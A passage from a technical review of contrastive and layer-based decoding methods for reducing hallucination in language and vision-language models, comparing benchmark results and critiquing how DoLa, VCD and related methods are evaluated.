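| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 30.2 → 34.4 | 29.4 → 18.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, with preferences | 23.6 → 19.7 | 22.4 → 18.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 30.5 → 30.8 | 26.8 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.9 → 26.1 | 28.2 → 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 42.1 → 41.9 | 43.6 → 40.4 |

DoLa makes entropy a worse guide to quality for all six models. It affects the probability of the answer less, and on average makes that probability a better guide for two of the models. On TriviaQA, however, it makes the probability a worse guide for all six, by 0.7 to 6.4 points.

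DoLa also makes models look more certain. On TriviaQA, it reduced the average entropy from 0.13 to 0.05 for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 0.80 to 0.41 for the preference-trained Llama 3 model, while their scores for answer quality barely changed. Some of this reduction is automatic, because the plausibility constraint removes all improbable tokens. A developer who wants to use the model's uncertainty could measure it on the original predictions, before DoLa is applied.

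SLED's much worse ratio on TriviaQA for Llama-2-7B-Chat (−12.7, against 63.0 for greedy decoding) is probably an artefact. The uncertainty score is a negative log-probability, which can't be below zero, yet SLED's average is about −1,700. The program must have treated scores on some other scale as probabilities. SLED's answers were not unusually bad. Its TriviaQA score was half a point below greedy decoding's, and it solved 47% of the programming problems, compared with 35% for greedy decoding.

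### Following facts supplied in the prompt

A stronger preference for remembered facts could be a drawback when the prompt contains newer ones. Many applications add retrieved documents to the prompt because the model's own knowledge may be out of date. Bi and colleagues tested this with MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions that come with altered facts. In one example, the prompt states that Stan Lee created the television programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The question asks for the official language of the country where the creator's spouse is a citizen. A model that follows the prompt should answer "German".

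All the methods made the models follow the altered facts less often. These are the percentages of expected answers when the prompt also contained ten worked examples:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.3 | 86.1 |
| DoLa | 66.5 | 70.2 |
| ITI | 67.5 | 74.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | – | 67.1 |
| TruthX | 32.7 | – |

DoLa lowered the score by 15 to 20 points in every variant of this test, with three, five or ten examples in the prompt and with or without written-out reasoning. The losses were similar or larger with MeLLo, a different procedure for supplying the facts, where DoLa lowered the score from 54.5% to 39.4% for the 7B model and from 63.8% to 35.6% for the 13B model.

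Bi and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence in what the model learned during training. They report that the methods lowered the logits of tokens for the new facts and raised those for the remembered ones, which supports their explanation. A general decline in reasoning could still account for part of the loss, and running the same questions without altered facts would show how much.

The way DoLa works may partly explain this effect. DoLa favours tokens that gain probability in the later layers, and Chuang and colleagues found that predictions of copied words settle earlier than those of names and dates. If the prompt's "German" is settled early and the remembered "English" gains probability in the last layers, the contrast favours "English" whenever it passes the plausibility constraint. This can't be the full explanation, because ITI has a similar effect without contrasting layers.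 ITI and TruthX push the model towards statements that are true in the real world, but the expected answers in this test are often false. TruthX, which had by far the largest loss, also had the highest TruthfulQA scores of the methods in the table.

This tendency may be useful when users try to mislead the model, for example by claiming that German is the official language of the US. It is harmful when a system supplies the model with a corrected price or the name of a new office-holder. TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, as these papers use them, would not reveal the problem, because their correct answers are always the ones that are true in the real world.

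### Repetition and creativity

There is less evidence about creative writing. Shi and colleagues scored how much models repeated themselves when continuing news articles, with higher scores meaning less repetition. DoLa raised the score of the Llama-2-7B base model from 1.8 to 51.7 but lowered that of the chat version from 87.7 to 47.2. The base model repeats itself badly with greedy decoding, so DoLa had a lot to correct. The chat model rarely did, and it probably became repetitive with DoLa because it failed to stop. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, the share of distinct words within an answer fell slightly with DoLa for two models and stayed almost the same for Zephyr.

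These metrics measure the variety of words within one text. Creativity also involves producing different ideas for the same prompt, and measuring that requires comparing several samples. DoLa's lower entropy would tend to make such samples more alike, but neither experiment tests this.

### Are tuned models harder to improve, or were the early gains inflated?

Sun suggests that instruction tuning has already achieved most of what changes to the output probabilities could achieve. Many errors remain, though, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct still fails on almost 40% of TruthfulQA by Sun's measure. A more plausible version is that tuned models are so confident that DoLa rarely has more than one token to choose from. Shi and colleagues found that the average entropy of Llama-2-7B's predictions fell from 1.05 in the base version to 0.27 in the chat version on GSM8K, and from 2.37 to 0.52 on news articles.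 This fits with *The Alignment Paradox*, which reports no meaningful gain on confident errors.

The GSM8K results of Shi and colleagues are the best evidence that tuning matters, because they used the same method on both versions of each model:

| Size of Llama 2 | DoLa's effect on the base model | DoLa's effect on the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| 13B | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 70B | +3.9 | −3.1 |

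The model's confidence explains why DoLa's gain would disappear, but not why it would become a loss. The losses must come from positions where more than one candidate token remains and DoLa selects a worse one. Tuning doesn't always remove the benefit, though. DoLa helped the Llama 3 model trained on examples, and in independent tests by Zhang and colleagues, it raised the combined TruthfulQA scores of all three Llama 2 chat models.

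Differences in scoring explain the multiple-choice gains better than tuning does. When Zhang and colleagues scored ordinary decoding the same way as DoLa, most of DoLa's improvement in MC2 disappeared on base models too. Bi and colleagues found the same mismatch between MC1 and MC2 on chat models. With DoLa, MC2 rose by about six points for both the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, while MC1 fell from 37.6% to 32.9% for the 7B model and from 37.7% to 37.3% for the 13B model.

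The gains in written answers on the original LLaMA models are harder to dismiss because fewer refusals explain only part of them, although the repetition penalty may also have contributed. A fair test of the effect of tuning would use the same code, questions and judge on a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Sun's study includes both versions of Llama-3-8B but reports DoLa only for the tuned one.

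## Tests that remove the contrast and keep the rest

Comparing a method with greedy decoding shows whether the method helps, but not which part of it is responsible. Contrastive methods subtract a weak prediction and also apply the plausibility constraint, which discards improbable tokens. DoLa adds a repetition penalty as well. If subtracting the weak prediction corrects the errors, the gain should disappear when researchers replace that prediction with something uninformative, such as a constant or random noise, and change nothing else.

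The clearest tests of this kind concern models that take an image as well as text. Here the weak prediction comes from the same model with a corrupted input, which should make it more likely to name objects that aren't in the picture. Most of the tests cover three methods:

- Visual Contrastive Decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image.
- Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction, for example that the model is a confused object detector.
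- Self-Introspective Decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that get the least attention in an early layer.

The tests combine the two predictions with the formula that O'Brien and Lewis used, usually at $\beta = 1$, and set the plausibility threshold at a tenth of the top token's probability. The main benchmark is POPE, which consists of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The correct answer is "yes" for half of them. The other half are about absent objects, which are random, popular (common in the image collection) or adversarial (often seen together with the objects in the picture).

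### The plausibility constraint by itself

Many of the reported gains on POPE are measured against sampling, which is a poor way to answer yes-or-no questions because it sometimes draws the less probable answer. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a picture without a mobile phone. The model assigns "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling is wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint's threshold of 9.1% rules out "yes", which makes the answer always correct without any contrast.

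Yin and colleagues then sampled with the constraint alone. The table shows how much accuracy rose over plain sampling, in percentage points, averaged over models and question types for three image collections.

| Image collection | VCD | ICD | SID | Constraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| A-OKVQA | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| COCO | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The paper reports in its text that the constraint improves GQA by about 2.5%, but the individual scores show gains of only 1.2 to 1.6 points. These gains are still large enough to account for the average gains of ICD and SID. The constraint reproduces about 70% of VCD's gain on GQA and just over half on COCO, and it produces a larger gain than VCD on A-OKVQA.

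For LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO and A-OKVQA, the scores for ICD and for the constraint alone are identical to the first decimal, including the share of "yes" answers. Either the misleading instruction made practically no difference or the paper lists the same results twice.

### Shifting the balance of yes and no

The constraint alone never changes the output of greedy decoding, so it can't explain gains there. VCD still raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's greedy-decoding accuracy on the random COCO questions from 87.1% to 88.6%. Yin and colleagues attribute this gain to the model answering "yes" more often. "Yes" was correct for half of the questions, but the model gave that answer to only 39.2% of them under ordinary greedy decoding. VCD raised the share to 46.4%.

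To test this explanation, they used two methods that simply favour "yes". One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. The table gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under greedy decoding, with the share of "yes" answers in brackets.

| Questions | Greedy | VCD | Added prompt | "Yes" when close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
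| COCO, random | 87.1 (39.2) | 88.6 (46.4) | 87.6 (40.2) | 89.6 (44.2) |
| COCO, adversarial | 83.6 (42.6) | 81.9 (53.1) | 83.7 (44.0) | 83.6 (50.1) |
| GQA, random | 89.4 (45.5) | 88.0 (53.6) | 89.4 (47.0) | 89.4 (52.9) |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9 (53.9) | 78.0 (63.3) | 80.5 (55.9) | 76.4 (65.9) |

Answering "yes" in close cases beat VCD on COCO in all nine combinations of model and question type. VCD lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations on GQA and A-OKVQA, where the models' answers were mostly more balanced already.

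The corrupted image explains the shift towards "yes". Noise hides objects, so the model answered "yes" to only 28.2% of the random COCO questions when given the noisy version. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "no" pushes the result towards "yes". In another example, LLaVA's count of the uncut fruits in a picture fell from four to three, two and then none as the noise increased. In both cases the corrupted image made the model miss objects, whereas VCD needs it to make the model invent them.

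A shift in the balance of yes and no answers could also explain why DoLa and DeCo both raised POPE scores although they work in opposite directions. But if a crude rule matches a method's score, that shows only that the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them. VCD could still correct some hallucinations, and testing this requires comparing its effect on right and wrong answers.

### Does the contrast single out wrong answers?

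A group at the Indian Institute of Technology Roorkee made this comparison in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images, once with the clean input and once with the corrupted one. At each layer they used the logit lens to read the margin, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The contrastive shift is the difference between the two margins:

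$$\Delta_\ell = m_\ell^{\text{clean}} - m_\ell^{\text{corrupted}}$$

At the output, the contrast adds this shift to the clean margin, so a negative shift makes "yes" less likely. The researchers looked at the questions to which the model answered "yes", about 260 of them wrongly and 3,453 correctly. A useful contrast should make "yes" less likely where it was wrong and leave the correct answers alone.

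They measured this with the AUC, the same statistic as the AUROC used for truth probes. Here it is the probability that the contrast pushes a random wrong "yes" further away from "yes" than a random correct one, and 0.5 again means chance. Suppose the shifts towards "yes" are −2 and +1 for two wrong answers, and 0 and +3 for two correct ones. The wrong answer has the lower shift in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Adding 5 to every shift would leave the AUC unchanged, although the contrast would then push both wrong answers towards "yes".

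| | VCD | ICD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.523 | 0.639 | 0.691 |
| Average shift, wrong "yes" | +3.32 | −0.17 | +1.61 |
| Average shift, correct "yes" | +3.60 | −0.06 | +3.11 |
| Wrong answers pushed further towards "yes" | 96.5% | 25.7% | 79.7% |
| Accuracy with the contrast | 85.04 | 85.04 | 85.89 |
| Accuracy with the average shift on every question | 86.48 | 84.93 | 86.43 |

VCD makes nearly all the wrong answers more certain, and its AUC is indistinguishable from chance. ICD and SID do better than chance, but neither is much use for correcting errors. ICD's shifts are tiny compared with the typical margin of 3.16, at which "yes" is about 24 times as probable as "no". SID pushes most wrong answers towards "yes", though less strongly than the correct ones.

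The paper's claim that the correction is unrelated to hallucination is therefore too strong for ICD and SID. The claim also relies on the finding that whether an answer is wrong explains less than 3% of the variation in their shifts. That figure is low partly because only 7% of the "yes" answers are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and bell-shaped distributions, an AUC of 0.69 would correspond to explaining about 11% of the variation.

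The researchers' explanation is that the model can still detect many of the objects from the corrupted input. A probe for the object's presence had an AUC of 0.78 to 0.94 on that input's hidden states, depending on the method. If this information also reaches the corrupted prediction, subtracting that prediction cancels much of the information that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

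To check that their test was sensitive, the researchers also built an artificial shift from a probe for the object's presence. It had an AUC of about 0.89. They also added small amounts of a selective shift to the methods' real shifts, and the test detected amounts 9 to 24 times smaller than the methods' average shifts.

In a second control, shown in the last two rows of the table, the researchers replaced every question's shift with a single constant, which can't contain any information about a particular image. Using each method's average shift as the constant raised accuracy for VCD and SID and lowered it by 0.11 points for ICD. Greedy decoding scored about 85.5%, and the best constant reached 86.9%. The researchers chose that constant on the test questions themselves, but because they fitted only one number to 9,000 questions, chance probably explains little of the gain. On this benchmark,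 changing the threshold for saying "yes" does at least as well as VCD or SID.

### The timing of the shift

The layer readings show where these effects occur. By layer 8, a probe could detect whether the object was present, with an AUC of 0.958. By layer 12, another probe could predict whether the model would wrongly say "yes", with an AUC of 0.970. For wrong answers, VCD's shift averaged 0.19 up to layer 12, peaked at 17.9 in layer 19, and fell to 3.3 at the output.

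The researchers rightly don't treat this gap as decisive. VCD subtracts the predictions only once, after the last layer, so it doesn't matter that the shift peaks later than the information becomes available. The high value at layer 19 may also come partly from the logit lens, whose readings at different layers may not be on the same scale. And even if a probe predicts the wrong answer at layer 12, later layers might still change it.

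### Random noise in place of the contrast

Captions require a different test because the model chooses many tokens in a row. The Roorkee group had models describe 500 COCO photographs. They also replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers of the same average and spread, and kept the plausibility constraint. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture, so lower is better.

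| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4 | – | – |
| Noise matched to SID | 51.5 | – | – |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Noise did at least as well as the contrast it replaced, though it is less clear that it did better, because a score on 500 captions has a margin of error of about 4 points. The constraint alone beat VCD on every model and SID on two of the three, and greedy decoding beat them all. Yin and colleagues also found that VCD raised the share of greedy captions with a false object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

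The constraint brings sampling close to greedy decoding for yes-or-no questions, but both critiques exaggerate this effect for longer text. The Roorkee group measured the vocabulary overlap between sampled and greedy answers from LLaVA, where 1 means the two use exactly the same tokens. The usual threshold raised the overlap only from 0.34 to 0.41, while a threshold that admitted only the top token raised it to 0.97.

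They also examined the contrastive adjustment for individual objects and concluded that it carries no signal about hallucination. But their figures for the ten most probable tokens at each step suggest that SID is an exception. Its average adjustment was 0.3 to 0.7 higher for real objects than for hallucinated ones on all three models, while VCD and ICD showed no comparable advantage. The researchers count an adjustment as selective only when it raises real objects and lowers hallucinated ones. However, probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so raising a real object more than a hallucinated one also helps.

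### Comparing right and wrong objects directly

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measured this relative effect. They made multiple-choice questions from 2,000 COCO images. Each question offered one object that was in the picture and four that weren't. Their measure, the contrastive grounding margin, is the adjustment for the right option minus the average adjustment for the wrong ones. They calculated it from the logits before applying any constraint. They also tested a fourth method, AvisC, which makes its weak prediction from the few image tokens that receive unusually high attention.

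| Method, on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy | Accuracy, contrast three times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1 | 87.2 |

The result for VCD agrees with the critiques. The other three methods, SID, AvisC and ICD, usually favour the right object, so not every contrast with a corrupted input fails as VCD does. SID corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct ones wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made only 15 wrong. ICD's success depends on the model. On the larger InstructBLIP model, its margin was positive for only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

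A positive margin can occur even if the weak prediction contained no useful errors. Suppose the corrupted input made the model indifferent between the five options. Subtracting this flat prediction at the usual strength would double every gap between the logits, just as halving the temperature would. The leading option, usually the right one, would become more probable. Chen and colleagues sampled the answers, so a lower temperature would also have raised accuracy. A comparison with greedy decoding, which doesn't depend on the size of the gaps, would show how much of the improvement comes from better ranking.

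### How much of this applies to DoLa

DoLa's weak prediction comes from an earlier layer that has processed the correct input. VCD's corrupted inputs may have failed partly because the model still recognised many of the objects, so subtracting the resulting prediction removed useful information. An early layer may not have retrieved the answer yet, and subtracting its prediction would then leave the answer intact. The VCD results therefore don't settle whether DoLa's contrast is informative.

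The constraint can't explain DoLa's results in greedily decoded text either. It may explain some of the gain in sampled answers and in multiple-choice scores, where implausible tokens receive a heavy penalty. The SLED experiments with a tiny evolution rate are close to a constraint-only test of a layer method, and most of the gain on FACTOR remained.

A shift in the balance of answers more plausibly explains DoLa's greedy text. On TruthfulQA, a general reduction in refusals would affect the combined score much as more "yes" answers affect the score on POPE. A matching control would lower the score of "I have no comment" by a constant until the model refused as rarely as it does with DoLa. This control probably couldn't reproduce the whole gain, because the share of truthful answers also rose among the questions the models didn't refuse.

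### The matching test for DoLa

A direct test would keep the model, the prompts, greedy decoding, the constraint and the repetition penalty of 1.2 that Chuang and colleagues used. It would replace only the earlier layer's log-probabilities, and several replacements would be informative:

- A constant would leave the repetition penalty as the only difference from ordinary greedy decoding, and so show how much the penalty contributes.
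- Random noise with the same spread as the real values would show whether any disturbance of this size has the same effect.
- The same layer's prediction for an unrelated prompt would preserve the layer's general preference for certain tokens but contain nothing about the question.

If DoLa gained as much when the earlier layer's prediction came from the unrelated prompt, its gains would not come from adding facts that the earlier layer lacked. It might instead be penalising tokens that are common in any context. If only the prediction from the real prompt helped, the contrast would depend on the question, but the missing facts could still have entered in the middle layers rather than the last ones.

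No one seems to have published this test. DoLa's random-layer control replaces one real layer with another, so the weak prediction is still somewhat informative. Contrasting with layer 0 is closer, and it kept most of the gain in MC2, but that was on multiple-choice questions, where the scoring itself inflates the gain.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It changes DoLa's rule for choosing a layer and tests two opposite criteria, one selecting the layer whose attention is most widely spread over the text and the other selecting the layer whose attention is most concentrated. If the exact layer mattered, the two criteria should give different results.

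| Model | Most spread, MC1 / MC2 / MC3 | Most concentrated, MC1 / MC2 / MC3 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.0 / 55.4 / 28.8 | 33.4 / 62.8 / 36.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.1 / 60.4 / 35.4 | 30.2 / 60.7 / 34.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 36.5 / 57.6 / 30.9 | 37.2 / 58.2 / 31.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0 / 56.3 / 29.9 | 35.0 / 56.3 / 29.9 |

The two rules give identical scores for Mistral-7B, although MC2 is more than 8 points above ordinary decoding. On FACTOR, they differ by less than one point for all six main models. For Gemma-7B, they selected layers from different halves of the network. This suggests that much of the multiple-choice gain comes from parts of the method that don't depend on the layer, such as the penalty for implausible tokens. LLaMA-7B is an exception, with a difference of more than 7 points in MC2 and MC3, so the layer's content or scale can still affect the scores. Sakai and colleagues tested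 only multiple-choice formats, so the question remains open for DoLa's written answers.

In some newer models, the early prediction may already be almost as uninformative as a constant. *PruneCD* reports that DoLa's early predictions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct have an average entropy of 11.75, compared with 1.37 for the full model. Giving all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce the maximum entropy, 11.76. With a prediction this flat, the subtraction changes a typical token's score by only about 0.15 relative to the others, so it can rarely reverse the order of the top two candidates unless they are nearly tied. This would explain why all of Sun's DoLa settings on the closely related Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored within a few points of greedy decoding.

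## What layer-by-layer readings show about right and wrong answers

Researchers can also look for late suppression without changing how a model writes. If late layers overwrite correct answers, then on questions the model gets wrong, the correct answer should lead at some earlier layer. People often cite three different results as evidence of this. Suppose a model says that the capital of Washington State is "Seattle". The results would then be:

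- A probe can tell from the hidden states that "Olympia" is correct.
- A lens ranks "Olympia" first at an earlier layer.
- The model would answer "Olympia" if it stopped at that layer.

A probe can succeed even if "Olympia" doesn't rank first at any layer, because it can use features that the output head ignores. If the logit lens does rank it first at some layer, a model stopped there would begin its answer with that token, because the lens uses the model's own output head. The rest of the answer would still have to be correct. With a tuned lens, the stopped model would also need the lens's learned correction. A high rank doesn't show that later layers use the information, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out.

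In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), a probe could read the correct count at every layer, but in one failed case the lens placed the correct "10" only among the top five tokens at layers 14 to 16, behind the wrong "8".

### Recognising an answer without producing it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether a model's hidden states reveal more factual knowledge than its output. They pair every correct answer to a question with every wrong one and measure knowledge as

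$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A model has hidden knowledge if scores from its intermediate states give a significantly higher average $K$ than any scores from its output probabilities.

Gekhman and colleagues used three output scores: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer.

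They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model judge them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma's scores were:

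| Candidate | Probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| $K$ | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks both correct answers above the incorrect ones, but assigns each a probability below one half. $K$ measures only the order of the candidates.

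The probe had a higher $K$ than every output score for all twelve combinations of model and question type. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also exclude questions where the model produced the correct answer in other words. In these cases, however, the reference answer was the only candidate that the model had not written. Adding wrong answers that the model did not write would show whether the probe favours such candidates in general.

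Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest out of the 1,000 raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the reference answer had always been among the candidates. Gemma had the largest gap in knowledge but gained only one percentage point.

These results don't show that late layers overwrite the answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe at every layer but kept only the one that did best on a separate set of questions, so their results don't compare what earlier and later layers contain. The probe also reads the model's state after the candidate answer has appeared in the text, so it measures whether the model can recognise "Volvo Buses" as correct. Late suppression would happen at the position before the answer, where the model has to produce the name itself.

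P(True), which comes from the final layer, was the best output score in every setting. This also suggests a different explanation, in which much of the model's ability to recognise a correct answer is still present there, but the model fails to produce the answer unprompted.

### Correct answers just below the top

A correct answer can also rank high in the final output without being first. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington State, with "Olympia" among its other probable tokens. They tested Llama-3-8B on questions drawn from DBpedia, a database of general facts. The top token matched the correct answer for 17.2% of questions, and at least one of the top five tokens matched it for 57.9%.

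These figures are too high as a measure of knowledge, because any token that shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer counts as a match. For example, "Wellington" would count as a match for "Washington". The same model's written answers were correct for only 5 to 10% of the questions, depending on how well known the subject was.

A second experiment gives a better idea of how many answers a decoding method could recover. Tao and colleagues blocked the tokens for "unsure", a reply the prompt had allowed. On the best-known subjects, accuracy rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for the 70B version. Blocking the reply therefore recovered some correct answers, but far fewer than one would expect from the top-five figure.

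Tao and colleagues read only the final layer, where "Olympia" ranks second. It could have risen to second in the late layers, fallen from first, or been second since the middle of the network, so a high final rank is compatible with all three hypotheses.

### Confident errors after instruction tuning

Errors that a model makes with near certainty are harder for any decoding method to correct. *The Alignment Paradox* compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 22,267 questions: 12,509 from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. It counts a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities is at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

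| Model | Confident errors, base → tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 14.1× | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 35.4× | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 15.7× | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 10.0× | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 19.8× | 4% → 23% |

The number of confident correct answers also rose in the tuned models, but only about two- to fourfold. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as real mistakes.

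The paper's counts are inconsistent, but every version shows a large increase in confident errors after tuning. Elsewhere in the paper, tuned Mistral-7B has 1,630 confident errors instead of 1,366, and tuned Qwen3-8B has 924 instead of 1,768. Mistral's accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning in the main results but rises in a breakdown by dataset.

Judging by the researchers' counts, the chat format seems to contribute at least as much to this increase as the changes in the models' weights, although the researchers attribute most of it to the weights. When they gave the tuned models the bare question without the chat format, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The base models made 63, 92 and 18 such errors, respectively, so removing the chat format eliminated between about half and 85% of the increase.

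### When the wrong answer takes the lead

To see where these errors arise, the researchers applied the logit lens to Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B at the position where the answer begins. They used 500 confident errors and 500 confident correct answers for each tuned model. The base models made few confident errors, so the researchers used fewer for them. For each answer, they recorded the layer from which the model's final top token stayed ranked first. The table gives the average layer as a percentage of the network's depth.

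| Model | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 87% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 89% | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen3-8B, tuned | 98% | 98% |

For wrong answers, Mistral's predictions stayed diffuse up to layer 26 of 32, with the top token's logit at most 0.3 above the runner-up's, which makes it about 1.3 times as probable. Within three more layers, the gap grew to over 4, or about 55 times as probable. No answer had a clear lead before the wrong one took over, so this doesn't look like a correct answer that leads in the middle layers and then loses. The top token also kept changing, so the later layers weren't simply sharpening an early prediction. Correct answers developed in nearly the same way, so a late change of prediction doesn't indicate an error.

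*The Alignment Paradox* also reports the rank of the correct answer's first token. In tuned Mistral-7B, this token ranked first in only 3.8% of confident errors, compared with 94.4% of confident correct answers. It can rank first even when the answer is wrong if, for instance, the right and wrong answers are people with the same first name. The paper describes the low rank in errors as suppression of the correct token, but a low rank doesn't show that the token ever ranked higher. The 3.8% also seems to describe the final output rather than the earlier layers, because it equals the weighted average of two figures in the paper's list of ranks, 1.9% for 320 PopQA errors and 7.2% for 180 TriviaQA errors. The same calculation gives 5.4% for Qwen3-8B.

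So we can't infer from the 3.8% how often the correct answer led in earlier layers. The diffuse predictions are better evidence, although they don't rule out that the correct answer was briefly ahead by a small margin.

How far down the correct token ended up depended on how well known the fact was:

| Model and questions | Median rank | Among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 42 | 21% |
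| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B, PopQA | 16 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 56% |

Even when the correct token ranked between second and fifth, its logit was typically 4.5 to 5.3 below the top token's, making it about 1% as probable or less. DoLa's plausibility constraint discards any token less than 10% as probable as the top one.

Probes again gave different results from the lens. A classifier trained to separate confident correct answers from confident errors had an AUROC of 0.74 at layer 8 of Mistral-7B and 0.81 at layer 31. Information about whether the answer is right therefore becomes easier to extract towards the end of the network, rather than disappearing. But this information can show that "Seattle" is probably wrong without identifying "Olympia" as the right answer.

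### Layer contrast on confident errors

The researchers then tested whether subtracting an earlier layer's logits could correct such errors. They tried 24 settings, varying the layer, the strength of the subtraction, and whether they first put the logits on a common scale. They tested the settings on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and accepted a setting only if it kept at least 97% of the correct answers. The table converts the published percentages for six settings into numbers of answers.

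| Model and layer | Logits | Strength | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, layer 31 | raw | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 31 | rescaled | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 20 | rescaled | 0.5 | 22 | 16 | +6 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 24 | raw | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 35 | rescaled | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 35 | raw | 0.2 | 2 | 198 | −196 |

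The best acceptable settings gained a net 2 to 4 answers out of 400. Using layer 20 of Mistral-7B corrected 11% of the errors, more than would be expected if the earlier layers contained nothing useful, but it also spoiled 8% of the correct answers. In normal use that would do more harm than good, because tuned Mistral-7B gives about three confident correct answers for every confident error. At the same rates, it would correct about 150 answers on the full set of questions and spoil about 330.

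The effect of using layer 35 of Qwen3-8B depends heavily on the scale of the logits. At the same strength, using raw logits lost 198 correct answers, while using rescaled logits lost none.

This was not a full test of DoLa, because the layer was fixed, the subtraction was much weaker than DoLa's, and the description includes no plausibility constraint. In a larger comparison in *The Alignment Paradox*, a similar subtraction eliminated 2 to 6% of confident errors in four tuned models. Greedy decoding, included as a control, eliminated 0.5 to 4% by itself, so the subtraction's own effect was smaller than those figures suggest.

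### Reading the early layers

All these readings come from the logit lens, which misses an answer until the model has converted it into a form that the output head can decode. Tuned Qwen3-8B's average lock-in at 98% of depth could partly reflect such a conversion in the last layer.

A tuned lens corrects for much of this. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on a 12-layer model, using 204,800 tokens of text. The figures are the percentage of tokens for which the top prediction was the actual next token.

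| After layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
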